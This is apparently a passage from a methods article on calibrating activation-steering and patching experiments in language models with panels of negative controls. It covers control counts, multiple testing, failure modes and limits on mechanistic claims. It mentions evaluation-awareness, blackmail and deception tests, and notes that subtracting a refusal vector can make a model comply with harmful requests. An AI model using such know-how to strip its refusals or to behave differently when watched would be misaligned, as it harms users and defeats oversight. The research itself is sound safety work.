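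A Bonferroni correction for 16 tests would have raised all of Lu's p-values to 0.16. This correction is needed when looking for any success among the 16 comparisons, but not when a claim requires all 16 to succeed.

In general, a researcher who wants an error rate of α across m tests needs at least

B = m/α − 1

controls per test. For 32 layers and α = 0.05, that is 639. Since each layer needs its own controls, the full experiment involves 20,448 control interventions.

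A selection-matched null over all 32 layers requires far fewer controls, because only the target's largest effect needs a p-value. Before comparing layers, the researcher divides each effect by the typical size of control effects at that layer. With 99 controls, this takes 3,168 control interventions, and the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. The method tests whether the best layer is unusual, but it doesn't test the other layers individually.

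Using only the minimum number of controls is also a poor choice. Suppose 3% of all possible irrelevant vectors have a larger effect than the target, so an unlimited panel would give a p-value of 0.03. With 19 controls, the target must have a larger effect than all of them to reach a p-value of 0.05, which happens 56% of the time. With 99 controls, up to four can have a larger effect than the target, and the p-value is 0.05 or lower 82% of the time. With 999 controls, it is almost always 0.05 or lower.

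### Testing many components with one panel

A sweep over attention heads may involve a thousand tests. *Simultaneous Hypothesis Testing Using Internal Negative Controls with An Application to Proteomics* (Gao and Zhao, 2023) addresses a similar problem with proteins from mouse brain cells. The experiment compared one mouse given a chemical treatment with one control mouse. Without repeated measurements, the researchers couldn't estimate the random error for any single protein.

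The treatment was meant to tag proteins on the cell's outer membrane. Of the proteins detected, 740 were outer-membrane proteins and 2,067 came from elsewhere in the cell, where the treatment should have had no effect. Gao and Zhao used those 2,067 as negative controls and computed a rank p-value for each membrane protein against all of them.

A Bonferroni correction for 740 proteins at 0.05 would need 14,799 controls. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false discoveries to a chosen level q, is less demanding. It sorts the m p-values and finds the largest k for which the kth smallest is at most qk/m. If several targets beat every control, they can all count as discoveries once there are at least

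k = m / (q(B + 1))

of them. With 740 tests, 2,067 controls and the q of 0.2 that Gao and Zhao used, two proteins are enough.

For a model with 1,024 attention heads and a q of 0.1, no head could count as a discovery unless at least 102 heads beat or nearly beat all 100 controls. With 1,000 controls, 11 heads that beat every control would be enough.

All these tests use the same controls, so their p-values are correlated. Gao and Zhao give conditions under which the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure remains valid despite this correlation. In a language model, it is harder to meet the requirement that one panel of controls be comparable with every head. Heads in late layers may have systematically larger effects on the output than heads in early layers, in which case the researcher would need a separate panel for each group of layers.

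### Near-duplicates

All these calculations assume that the controls are independent of each other. Suppose a researcher writes prompts for ten unrelated concepts and rewords each set in nine other ways. This gives 100 vectors, but the biases of the ten versions of each concept have a correlation of 0.9. For estimating μ, the effective number of controls is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) = 100 / (1 + 9 × 0.9) ≈ 11

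where m is now the size of each cluster and ρ is the correlation within it. For estimating σ, the 100 vectors are worth about 12. A calibrated test that treats them as 100 independent controls would have a false positive rate of about 10%.

The rank p-value is affected too. The formula gives a minimum of 0.0099, but with normally distributed effects, an irrelevant target would have a larger effect than all 100 vectors about 4% of the time.

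Researchers can check for duplicates before running the model on any test prompts. If effects are roughly proportional to the vectors, and nothing is known about which directions matter, the correlation between two vectors' effects is about equal to their cosine similarity. An approximate effective number for estimating σ is then

n² / Σ cos²(v_i, v_j)

where the sum runs over all pairs, including each vector with itself. For 100 random directions in a space with 4,096 dimensions, this gives 98. For 100 random directions within an eight-dimensional subspace, it gives about 7.5.

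Correlated random error does much less harm. *An Augmented Method for Empirical p-value Calibration in Observational Studies* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports simulated studies with 10,000 people and 100 outcome controls whose noise was correlated. The original calibration still had about the right false positive rate on average, but the rate varied more between simulations than it did with the paper's alternative method. That method averages each control's estimates over 2,000 random subsamples of the data before fitting the distribution.

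In this simulation, only the noise was correlated. A hidden confounder affected all the outcomes, but its strength was chosen independently for each one, so the 100 biases still provided 100 separate pieces of information about σ. The simulation therefore resembles a steering experiment in which different vectors share prompts. We can infer little from it about a panel of reworded concepts, where the biases are nearly the same.

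### What drug researchers do

Schuemie's rule of thumb is 50 to 100 negative controls, to cover a diverse mix of biases and allow calibration. Bots and colleagues likewise say that calibration needs more controls than detecting bias does, because it has to estimate a whole distribution.

Real panels are often at or below the lower end of that range. For the 2014 paper, Schuemie and colleagues found 37 suitable drugs for liver injury and 67 for gut bleeding. Three of the liver injury drugs and more than 20 of the gut bleeding drugs had too little data to compute an estimate, which left 34 and 46. They report, from an initial investigation of the minimum number, that these were enough. The original study of calibrated confidence intervals used 50 outcomes, and the depression data that Mulgrave et al analyzed had 52.

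Researchers have also tried much smaller panels of 5, 10 and 15 negative controls. They found an association between high blood pressure and peripheral artery disease among people with type 2 diabetes in UK Biobank, a large British health database. After adjustment for measured confounders, 4 of the 15 controls were also significant. The calibrated p-value for the association was between about 0.004 and 0.006 with each panel size.

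This stability is encouraging, but the small-panel correction would raise the p-values. If the standard errors were similar, a calibrated p-value of 0.005 would become 0.06 to 0.08 with five controls, depending on how the researchers estimated σ, and about 0.02 with 15. In simulations by the same team, calibration generally kept the false positive rate close to 5%, and did so more reliably with more controls.

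### Covering the relevant kinds of bias

The 50–100 rule also makes a panel likely to include uncommon kinds of bias. If 5% of the possible controls share a bias, such as concept vectors that happen to overlap with the model's representation of a test, a random panel of n controls has a 1 − 0.95ⁿ chance of including at least one of them. That chance is 64% with 20 controls, 92% with 50 and 99% with 100, and exceeding 95% takes at least 59. A single example is enough to show that the bias exists, but not to estimate how common or how large it is.

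If a method of building controls never produces a particular bias, adding more controls built that way can't reveal it. In simulations by Hwang and colleagues, using 30 controls instead of five hardly helped when the controls lacked the target's confounder.

A researcher who can run 150 controls should usually test 50 concept vectors, 50 label-shuffled vectors and 50 random directions, instead of 150 of one kind. Each control family needs its own fit, so the requirements for estimating σ or reaching a small p-value apply to each family separately.

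Drug researchers run out of suitable controls because a limited number of drugs are both common and well studied, but steering researchers can generate as many random or shuffled vectors as they need. Concept vectors take more work because someone has to write or collect the prompts and check that each concept is unrelated to the behavior.

### Panel sizes and computing costs

The table below applies these calculations to common claims. It counts independent controls within one family and assumes 100 prompts for every intervention, including the target.

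| Claim | Negative controls | Model runs |
|---|---|---|
| One direction chosen in advance, calibrated p < 0.05 | 50 (20 at the least, with the t correction) | 5,100 |
| One direction chosen in advance, rank p < 0.05 | 99 (minimum 19) | 10,000 |
| One direction chosen in advance, rank p < 0.01 | 499 (minimum 99) | 50,000 |
| The best of 32 layers, with the search repeated for each control | 99 | 320,000 |
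| Each of 32 layers separately, rank p-values with Bonferroni correction | 639 per layer (the minimum) | 2,048,000 |
| A list of heads from 1,024, with at most 10% false discoveries expected | 1,000 shared controls | 202,400 |

With the recommended numbers of controls, a single target direction passes the rank p-value test if at most four controls beat it. A researcher can stop running controls as soon as a fifth beats it, because the test has already failed.

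The amount of computation in a run depends mainly on whether the model has to write an answer. The refusal metric needs only the probabilities of the first token, so a run takes about 1.6 trillion arithmetic operations for a model with 8 billion parameters and a prompt of 100 tokens. A GPU that sustains 300 trillion operations per second could finish 10,000 runs in about a minute, and the two million runs for separate tests of 32 layers in about three hours. The computation required is therefore no reason to use only five or ten controls for this kind of outcome.

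Long scenarios take much more compute. If each run of a blackmail test produces 10,000 tokens, a panel of 99 controls with 100 runs per vector produces about 100 million tokens, and a judge has to read them all. Researchers with limited compute should usually cut runs per vector before cutting controls.

For example, suppose the blackmail rate is near 50% and the changes caused by irrelevant vectors have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With 20 controls and 100 runs each, the standard error of each rate is 5 points, and the typical error in σ is about 17%. With 40 controls and 50 runs each, the standard error rises to 7 points, but the error in σ falls to 13% and the lowest possible rank p-value falls from 0.048 to 0.024.

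## When does the calibrated p-value mislead?

The calibrated p-value can be wrong even when the negative controls are numerous, varied and precisely measured. Some mistakes make the fitted distribution too narrow, so that an irrelevant direction looks specific, while others make it too wide and hide a real effect. A few extra runs are often enough to detect these mistakes.

### The target was tuned and the controls were not

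Steering researchers usually try many settings before they report one. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, searches every second layer from about a quarter to four fifths of the way through a model. For some methods it also tries whole-number strengths from −3 to 3. In a 32-layer model, this gives about 54 settings, not counting a strength of zero. The benchmark then selects the setting that scores best on validation prompts.

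If the researcher runs the controls only at the setting where the target had its largest effect, the target has an unfair advantage, because a control might have had a larger effect at another layer. In the worked example, the target's effect of 1.20 had a p-value of 0.035. Suppose the researcher also took each irrelevant vector's largest effect across nine layers, and that its nonspecific effects at those layers were independent. That largest effect would average 0.89, compared with 0.30 at a single layer, with a standard deviation of 0.24, and the target's p-value would be about 0.28. Effects at neighboring layers are probably correlated, so the real correction would be smaller.

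Raj tuned the settings based on the targets' own effects and ran the controls only at those settings. The targets' average effect barely fell on new prompts, from 0.125 to 0.124, but retesting doesn't remove the advantage that this tuning gives the targets over the controls. Raj treats the comparison with the controls as descriptive because there were only 20 controls, not because of the tuning.

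A researcher can detect the problem by running about ten controls over the whole grid and comparing each one's best effect with its effect at the target's setting. If the gap is large, every control needs its own search, as in a selection-matched null. A remedy that takes less compute is to choose the settings without looking at the behavior. Luo and colleagues used only neutral prompts to set the strength of every vector, including the target. In a later experiment, they also chose the layer using only the prompts from which they had built the vector.

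Treating the target and controls differently can also make the test too strict. *SteeringSafety* normally discards directions that change the model's next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions. If the controls don't go through the same filter, the panel will include vectors too disruptive to have been chosen as the target.

### Some controls act on the behavior

The trait vectors that Li and colleagues tested changed refusal largely because they overlapped with the refusal direction. Vectors for sycophancy and self-awareness pointed away from refusal, while the vector for coordination with other AI systems pointed toward it. In a panel of negative controls for refusal, the effects of such vectors would partly cancel in the mean but make σ large.

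Plotting the controls' effects against their cosine similarity to the target can reveal this. In five of the six models, overlap explained at least 85% of the variation. Removing the explained part would shrink σ to at most √0.15, or 39%, of its original size. In the worked example, σ would fall from 0.40 to about 0.155, and the calibrated z would rise from 2.1 to 4.2.

One decision could therefore turn modest evidence into strong evidence, and that decision is partly circular. It assumes the overlapping part changes refusal because it represents refusal, which is what the test is supposed to establish. Setting a similarity cutoff in advance keeps the results from influencing which controls are excluded, but it relies on the same assumption. The mixture model for invalid drug controls doesn't solve this, because it identifies outliers without explaining them. Reporting both p-values is safest.

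### The controls came from a different strength, prompt set or model

*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) steered five traits and found that they responded to increasing strength in three different ways. For autonomy and deference, the effect grew until the output suddenly collapsed. For eagerness to use tools, moderate steering made performance worse, but strong steering produced a new, stable behavior. For persistence and risk calibration, steering only suppressed the model's usual behavior. No single rule could convert an effect measured at one strength into the effect at another for all five traits.

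Models also differ in how strongly they respond to the same overlap. Li and colleagues tested steering vectors on harmful requests in adversarial wording. They estimated that each additional 0.1 of cosine similarity to the refusal direction lowered the rate of unsafe answers, per unit of steering strength, by about 4 percentage points in the 7-billion-parameter Llama model and 19 points in the largest Qwen model. The same panel of concepts could therefore have a σ several times larger in one model than in another.

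Even the same layer may not be comparable between models. Reblitz-Richardson patched activations to remove the harmful content of a request. In Llama-3.1-8B, this lowered the refusal measure at layers 8, 12 and 14 but hardly changed it at layer 16, where the model's answer was apparently already determined. In OLMo-3-7B, the patch still had a large effect at layer 16. Controls run at a layer where the answer is already determined would give a σ that is too small for testing an earlier layer.

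New prompts can change the results too. Raj built sycophancy vectors from questions about either politics or language-processing research and tested them on the other subject. Where the original effect was clear, the effect on the other subject was typically less than half as large. The sign of a hallucination vector determined which way it shifted multiple-choice answers, but in written answers both signs increased hallucination slightly. These were target vectors, but there is no reason to expect controls to be more stable.

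Before reusing a published μ and σ, a researcher can rerun ten of the old controls in the new setting and calculate their calibrated z-scores. If the old fit still holds and the errors are roughly independent, the sum of the ten squared scores will exceed 18.3 only 5% of the time. The check would detect a doubling of the total standard deviation 92% of the time, but a 50% increase only about 62%. Refitting the distribution in the new setting is better whenever the runs take little compute.

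### A few dimensions dominate the activations

Covariance-matched random directions are meant to resemble the directions a model uses, but in some models nearly all of them point the same way. Reblitz-Richardson discovered this while testing whether various directions lay within a three-dimensional "moral subspace" built from texts with moral content. The score, from 0 to 1, is the length of the part of a unit vector that lies inside the subspace. A direction stands out only if it scores above the 95th percentile of covariance-matched random directions.

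That percentile was 0.36 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.92 in Qwen2.5-7B, so almost no direction could stand out in Qwen. A second test used the cosine similarity between two directions. Its 95th percentile was 0.26 in OLMo-3-7B, 0.90 in Llama and 0.995 in Qwen, so two directions in Qwen had to be nearly identical to count as unusually similar.

The cause is a few dominant dimensions, such as the one that holds 59% of the variance in Qwen. The largest holds 32% in Llama but only 1.4% in OLMo. The participation ratio estimates how many directions share the variance:

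PR = (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²

where λ_i is the variance along the ith principal direction. If k directions have equal variance and the others have none, PR is k.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PR of the raw activations | 1.0 | 1.5 | 43 |
| PR after rescaling every dimension to the same variance | 39 | 89 | 94 |

Reblitz-Richardson's problem concerned geometric scores, but the same controls would also distort a steering calibration. If the controls are all nearly the same vector with a random sign, their effects will form two clusters, and σ will depend almost entirely on whether that direction affects refusal.

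Rescaling usually solves this, but in one comparison it led to the opposite conclusion from removing the dominant dimensions. After rescaling, the refusal direction scored 0.20 and the comparison directions scored 0.10. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the dominant dimensions instead, the refusal direction scored 0.21 and the comparison directions scored 0.45 to 0.55. Reblitz-Richardson recommends changing the token position or the prompt format when the two methods disagree. Rescaling can also flatten real structure in the activations, so it is most trustworthy when the conclusion is the same without it, as in OLMo.

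### A positive control scores below the random directions

The moral test still fails at the last token before OLMo's answer, even though no dimension dominates there. When each known moral direction was tested against the subspace spanned by the others, the scores were 0.40 to 0.47, below the random directions' 95th percentile of 0.557.

The PR at this token is only 14.7. In a space with 14.7 equally important dimensions, a random unit vector typically has a projection of length √(3/14.7) = 0.45 onto any three-dimensional subspace. The moral directions therefore scored about as high as expected by chance. Rescaling lowered the percentile only to 0.52.

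The measurement is therefore invalid at this position, but the test worked at the tokens of the request, where the activations vary in many more directions.

A low PR alone doesn't disqualify a position. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, has a PR of about 13 at the corresponding token, but its positive control scored 0.53, above the percentile of 0.48.

Planted effects, such as steering vectors already known to affect refusal, can show whether a steering experiment is able to detect an effect. If these vectors don't stand out from the controls at a given layer and position, the experiment can't test a claim about refusal there, and a nonsignificant result for the target vector isn't evidence that it has no effect.

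### Refusal is already near 0% or 100%

Suppose a model refuses 98% of the test prompts. An irrelevant vector can raise this rate by at most 2 percentage points but can lower it by up to 98, so the controls' effects will have a long tail on one side.

Reblitz-Richardson encountered this ceiling when swapping activations between pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one not. Llama refused 83% to 100% of the harmful requests. The swap changed Llama's refusal measure erratically, with a median of +0.029 and a standard deviation of 0.31. In OLMo, which refused less readily, the same swap produced a consistent change of −0.083.

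In Llama, the swap consistently changed the model's moral judgment of the requests, although the refusal result alone suggested that the experiment had failed. Measuring a second outcome can distinguish a failed intervention from an outcome that has no room to change. Reblitz-Richardson also calculated from the existing data that no feasible number of additional pairs would have settled the refusal question.

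Requests that the model refuses about half the time avoid the problem, but some models have few such requests. In GPT-OSS-20B, only 5.6% of the items fell in the middle range, because the refusal rate jumps almost directly from low to high.

A stronger intervention may still change such a model's decision. Reblitz-Richardson inserted text arguing for compliance into GPT-OSS's reasoning. At first this changed none of seven refusals, which made the decision look irreversible, but with so few items the true rate could have been as high as about 43%. In a later test with arguments of graded strength, the strongest changed six of ten refusals, and five of ten in a replication.

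Another option is to compare the strengths needed to produce the same effect. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) points out that a ratio of gains breaks down at a ceiling, while a horizontal shift of the curve relating strength to effect can still be estimated. For refusal, a researcher could find how strongly each vector must be subtracted to lower the rate from 98% to 50%, then compare the target with the controls. Some controls may never reach 50%, but the rank p-value can still include them because it depends only on whether they require more strength than the target.

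### Effects that come in jumps

The normal distribution fits poorly when a vector has almost no effect until it crosses a threshold. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) gradually changed the activations for one prompt into those for another. The output stayed nearly the same over large regions and then changed sharply at a boundary. These boundaries were sharper after more training and in larger models.

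*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) reports similar plateaus when activations in six models were rotated toward different directions. By one measure, some directions were up to about 70 times as sensitive as others. In Gemma 2 9B, rotating activations toward directions for wealth and gender disturbed later layers more than rotating them by the same angle toward random directions.

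One formula makes the response depend on the sum of the pth powers of a vector's components along the model's features. If p is 2, it doesn't matter how the vector divides its length among equally sensitive features. For directions built from concepts, p was about 2.3. At that value, a vector spread evenly over n such features must be n^(1/2 − 1/p) times as long as a vector along one feature to have the same effect. It must be only 5% longer for two features, but 57% longer for 1,000, if the formula holds that far. A random direction spread over many features could therefore stay below a threshold that a concept vector of the same length crosses.

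In an invented example, nine out of ten irrelevant vectors stay below the threshold. Their effects on the refusal log-odds average 0, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The other tenth cross it, and their effects average 2.0, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Ignoring random error, the whole panel has a mean of 0.20 and a σ of 0.61. Fitting a single normal distribution gives these error rates:

| Intended false positive rate | Actual false positive rate |
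|---|---|
| 5% | 10% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 1.5% |

A target with an effect of 2.0 would have a calibrated p-value of 0.003, even though 5% of irrelevant vectors have an effect at least that large. The fit also makes some p-values too large. A target with an effect of −0.6 would have a p-value of 0.19, although practically no irrelevant vector lowers the log-odds that much.

The leave-one-out check could easily miss this. In a panel of 60, it would flag about six controls instead of the expected three, but a calibrated test also flags six or more 8% of the time. A histogram would show the two clusters more clearly. With only 20 controls, there is a 12% chance that none crosses the threshold. The fitted σ would then be about 0.1, and the target's z-score would be near 20.

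The rank p-value avoids the problem. Among 60 controls, about three would have effects at least as large as the target's 2.0, which gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.07. A mixture of two normal distributions would also describe the panel well, as long as the researcher keeps both groups.

How researchers score an outcome can also create a threshold. Reblitz-Richardson steered Llama on 100 requests, using a direction for harmfulness and 20 random directions of the same length. The harmfulness direction moved the score for every request further from the cutoff, so it didn't change any replies. Random directions moved the scores toward the cutoff, and at the higher strength some changed more than 80% of the replies. Counting changed replies would make the harmfulness direction seem to have no effect, although its effect on the score was large and consistent.

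*Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models* (2026) found a similar problem in models that look for pneumonia on chest X-rays. With a fixed cutoff for a diagnosis, some of the 20 random vectors greatly changed the accuracy score. In one model, the effects of all three chosen steering vectors fell within or near the range of the random vectors' effects.

### Leaving out a whole control family

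Leave-one-out compares each control with others built by the same recipe, so every control can pass while the target differs from all of them.

The SteerCheck data show how large the difference between families can be. Luo and colleagues' random directions changed the logit difference by 1.12 on average, with a 95th percentile of 2.35. A normal distribution with that mean and 95th percentile has a standard deviation of about 0.75 and puts 95% of effects between −0.3 and 2.6. Presumably, about 5% of the random directions would fall outside that range, as expected.

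Roughly half of the label-shuffled directions would have counted as significant against the random controls. About a quarter had a cosine similarity to the target of at least 0.5, and these typically had effects of 3.6 or more. A similar share pointed the opposite way, with effects of about −0.7 or lower. Some of this excess may be a real effect of the target that the shuffled directions retained, so the comparison shows that the two families of controls give different results, but not which is right.

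Researchers could routinely check for disagreements between control families with a leave-one-family-out test. They would fit μ and σ to one family, compute calibrated p-values for every control in the other families, and repeat this for each family. Three families, such as random, label-shuffled and concept vectors, give six comparisons. If the distribution fitted to the concept vectors gives about 5% false positives in both of the other families, it is a reasonable choice for the target. If no family passes, researchers should report the target's p-value against each one and base the claim on the largest.

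Even a successful check provides limited evidence, because three families give only three observations of how recipes differ. Suppose their mean effects are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8. If the target's recipe were a fourth draw from the same normal distribution, the 95% prediction interval for its mean effect would extend up to 2.2, before counting variation within the family. Few steering effects would be large enough to be convincing against that range.

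Dividing the controls into families also cannot reveal a bias that affects only the target, such as the bias from the missing confounder in one of the simulations by Hwang and colleagues.

### A wide distribution can hide a real mechanism

The remedies so far often increase σ or replace a small p-value with a larger one, which makes real effects harder to detect. Drug-safety researchers have measured this loss of power. In *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Using Routinely Collected Healthcare Data*, Schuemie, Arshad and colleagues (2022) tested 25 versions of common study designs on six vaccines or vaccine groups, with 93 negative control outcomes.

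One of these outcomes was a bruised toe. Comparing people vaccinated against swine flu with the previous year's rate suggested that the vaccine quadrupled the risk, while a self-controlled design found a ratio of 1.07. Calibration brought false positives closer to 5% but often caused the designs to miss more real effects. The team had planned to measure how quickly each design detected 80% of the simulated positive controls, but almost none did so within the study period, so the team lowered the target to 50%. Only designs with little initial bias could detect small effects.

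A steering experiment has the same trade-off. Suppose a vector has a specific effect of 1.0 on the log-odds of deception, which multiplies the odds by 2.7, and that 100 prompts give a standard error of 0.15. Averaged over possible nonspecific effects, the calibrated test would detect it this often:

| Experiment | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| σ = 0.60, 100 prompts, threshold 0.05 | 37% |
| σ = 0.60, unlimited prompts, threshold 0.05 | 38% |
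| σ = 0.60, 100 prompts, threshold 0.20 | 63% |
| σ = 0.20, 100 prompts, threshold 0.05 | 98% |

More prompts hardly help here either. A weaker intervention might help, but only if it reduces σ by a larger factor than it reduces the specific effect.

For some safety questions, a missed effect is worse than a false alarm. If steering against evaluation awareness reveals misbehavior, but a wide null distribution makes the result nonsignificant, developers might dismiss a real warning. Schuemie and colleagues note that missed vaccine risks can seriously harm people, while too many false alarms damage public confidence and overwhelm the people who investigate them. A steering researcher could first screen directions at a p-value threshold of 0.20, accepting more false positives, and then retest the promising ones in a better experiment with new controls.

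Researchers should also report the smallest effect their experiment could reliably detect. With a σ of 0.60 and 100 prompts, the test detects a specific effect at least 80% of the time only if the effect is about 1.7 or larger, enough to multiply the odds by more than five. A nonsignificant result can't rule out smaller effects. Luo and colleagues describe their own negative finding as a failure to establish specificity, not as evidence of its absence.

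An intervention's total effect can still matter when its calibrated p-value is nonsignificant. If subtracting a vector makes a model comply with harmful requests, anyone with access to the model's weights can use the vector for that purpose, whether or not it represents refusal.

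## Does a significant calibrated effect show that the proposed mechanism is right?

Suppose a refusal vector reaches a calibrated p-value of 0.0001 against every control family. This is strong evidence that adding the vector changes refusal more than adding comparable irrelevant vectors does. But "this direction controls refusal" usually also implies that the direction represents refusal rather than harm, danger or disagreement, and that the model uses this direction when it refuses a request without any intervention.

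Calibration tests only the specific effect, because the controls show only how much irrelevant interventions change the behavior. In SteerCheck, Luo and colleagues built vectors from the gradient of the sycophancy score, and the strongest one stood out from all the controls. This isn't evidence that the model represents sycophancy along the gradient, or that it uses that direction when it flatters someone.

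### Different vectors with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behavior alone can't reveal which direction represents a concept. For a small intervention, the change in the logits is about Jv, where v is the steering vector and the matrix J describes how the later layers respond. If those layers ignore some other vector v₀, so that Jv₀ = 0, then

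J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

The vectors v and v + v₀ have the same effect on every output, even though they can point in very different directions. They would therefore have the same calibrated p-value against the same controls.

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested whether different steering vectors can have similar effects, using vectors for five traits, including politeness and truthfulness, in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Adding a random perpendicular vector of length 1 to the steering vector shifted the trait scores by only about 0.12 standard deviations on average in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. Vectors built by a different method also had effects similar to those of the original vectors, although their cosine similarity to the originals ranged from −0.54 to 0.32.

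The experiments are weaker evidence than the algebra. A vector of length 1 may be too short to have much effect in models of this size. If two vectors point in partly opposite directions but the text comes out equally positive with either one, perhaps neither changed the text much.

### A test that rejects every null

A test can reject every irrelevant candidate and still accept many that are not what they appear to be. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* shows this for sparse-autoencoder features in two small Pythia language models, at two layers each. The researchers labeled each feature with the token that was most over-represented right after the places where the feature was active. A feature passed if its token was more than 4 times as frequent there as overall.

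They also ran the test on four candidates that should fail in each of the four settings: a random direction, a feature with shuffled coordinates, a noisy copy of a feature, and a feature that was almost never active. All 16 failed. But when they removed the features that had passed, this selectively hurt the labeled tokens in only 45% of cases, compared with 0.5% for matched controls. Enrichment therefore carries some information about what a feature does, but more than half of the labels had no support from the removal test.

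Rejecting all 16 nulls is also less impressive than it looks, because almost any threshold would have done so. None of them had an enrichment above 1.2, even though the noisy copies came from features with an enrichment of 137 or more.

Some of the unsupported features may have real effects that removal fails to detect. To find out, the researchers removed gradient directions that should have mattered for the labeled token:

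| Setting | Features supported by removal | Gradient directions detected | Gradient directions with the opposite effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 24% | 79% | 0% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 54% | 100% | 0% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 58% | 55% | 19% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 42% | 7% | 93% |

Removing a gradient direction at the layer in the bottom row usually hurt the labeled token less than other tokens, so the positive control failed there. The 7% in that row therefore doesn't prove that removal is nearly useless at that layer. The same test still supported 42% of the real features.

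In the two Pythia-160M settings, where the positive controls worked, the test detected 90% of them and supported 40% of the features. If the test were equally sensitive to real features, about 44% of them (0.40/0.90) would have the proposed effect. Missed effects would then account for only about 4 percentage points of the 60% of features that the test didn't support. But real features may have weaker effects than gradient directions, in which case the test would miss more of them.

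### When several pathways are each sufficient

A model can also use a component whose removal changes nothing. Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined when several causes are each enough to produce it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example, in which a network copies an input X, either 0 or 1, to two components, A and B. The network outputs 1 if either component is 1.

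Because either component, A or B, is enough to produce the behavior, removing only one would show no effect in a calibrated test, even though the network uses both. A researcher who looks for the smallest circuit that reproduces the behavior will find two, A alone and B alone. They are equally simple, so simplicity gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

In this network, other interventions distinguish the explanations. If the researcher sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the output becomes 1, which the B-only explanation does not predict. Setting B to 1 likewise rules out the A-only explanation, leaving only the explanation with both components. In a large model, backup pathways may operate only in certain contexts, so nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the explanations.

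The paper calls this problem non-identifiability, meaning that several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well and more data of the same kind won't show which is right. The measured effect of patching a component is well defined, but it doesn't establish that the component is the one place where the model computes the behavior. Refusal could easily be such a case, since steering with any of 11 distinct refusal directions produced much the same trade-off.

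Patching effects are hard to interpret for a related reason. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that a component's patching effect depends partly on the state of other components. In a well-studied GPT-2 circuit, these interactions caused patching to miss some components and made others look more important than they were.

### What patching one site at a time can miss

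Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, work out which interactions researchers can't detect if they patch only one site at a time. Let a and b be the outputs of two attention heads, measured as changes from their normal values. Head A comes earlier, and changing it by a moves head B to ma. Suppose the true effect on the logit difference is

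a + b + 5a(b − ma)

The last term is zero if the researcher patches only A, because then b = ma, and also if the researcher patches only B, because then a = 0. Every single-site experiment is therefore consistent with plain addition. But with m = 0.2 and both heads set to 1, the effect is 6, whereas plain addition would give 2.

The number of interactions hidden from single-site patching grows quickly with the number of sites. A cubic function of two variables has 10 coefficients, and single-site patching determines only 7 combinations of them, leaving 30% undetermined. With five sites, a cubic has 56 coefficients and single-site patching determines 16 combinations, leaving 71.4% undetermined. These figures assume that each head responds linearly to earlier ones. With idealized softmax connections, no polynomial interaction is completely hidden.

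Real models don't follow the lines exactly. Kadu and colleagues examined 185 runs in GPT-2 small and two Qwen models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, after excluding runs in which the output barely varied. Single-site patching always had some sensitivity to a cubic interaction. But in 171 runs, the interaction predicted from the connection between the sites would have been more than ten times as visible, in mean square, with both sites patched together. In 180 runs, this advantage was larger than for 95% of random directions. These results measure how easily an experiment could detect the interaction and don't establish whether the model has one.

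To look for a real interaction, they ran the model with both heads changed, with each head changed while the other stayed fixed, and with neither changed. The contrast is

T = Y(both) − Y(A only) − Y(B only) + Y(neither)

where Y is the logit difference. T is zero if B has the same effect whether or not A has changed.

They applied this to a GPT-2 circuit that identifies the recipient in a sentence. For example, if Mary and John visit a store and John then gives someone a drink, the circuit fills in "Mary". Head A was one of the earlier heads that steer attention away from the repeated name, and head B was one of the later heads that copy the remaining name to the output. In a typical run, T was 2.6% of B's usual effect, although the largest value in a run was typically 17%. T was also small on 24 new prompts. Adding the two effects was therefore a good approximation here, but single-site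 data couldn't have established that. A cubic model fitted to those data predicted T with a typical error of 7.45 logits, compared with 0.01 for assuming that T was zero.

The experiment fixed B's output, so it didn't test how A changes what B writes, which is the main way the circuit is supposed to work. The comparison with negative controls was also inconclusive, because in 157 of the 268 runs with supposedly irrelevant early heads, T was too close to numerical noise to measure reliably.

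### Effects through an unused pathway

A patch can also produce exactly the predicted behavior through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this happens when researchers patch only one direction of an activation instead of the whole activation. Their simplest example is a network that outputs its own input. From an input x it computes three hidden values:

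h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

The output is 2h₂ + h₃. Since h₂ is always zero, h₃ carries the signal, though a nonzero h₂ would also affect the output. The first value, h₁, varies with the input but has no effect on the output.

Suppose a researcher patches from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The patch adds 2 to both h₁ and h₂, so the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it would if the direction carried the input. This happens because the patch uses the difference in h₁ between the runs, which has no effect on the output, to activate h₂, which is normally inactive.

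Directional ablation, the method used to remove the refusal direction, gives the same false impression. With an input of 5, it changes the hidden values from (5, 0, 5) to (2.5, −2.5, 5), and the output falls to zero. A researcher could conclude from the two experiments that the direction is both sufficient and necessary.

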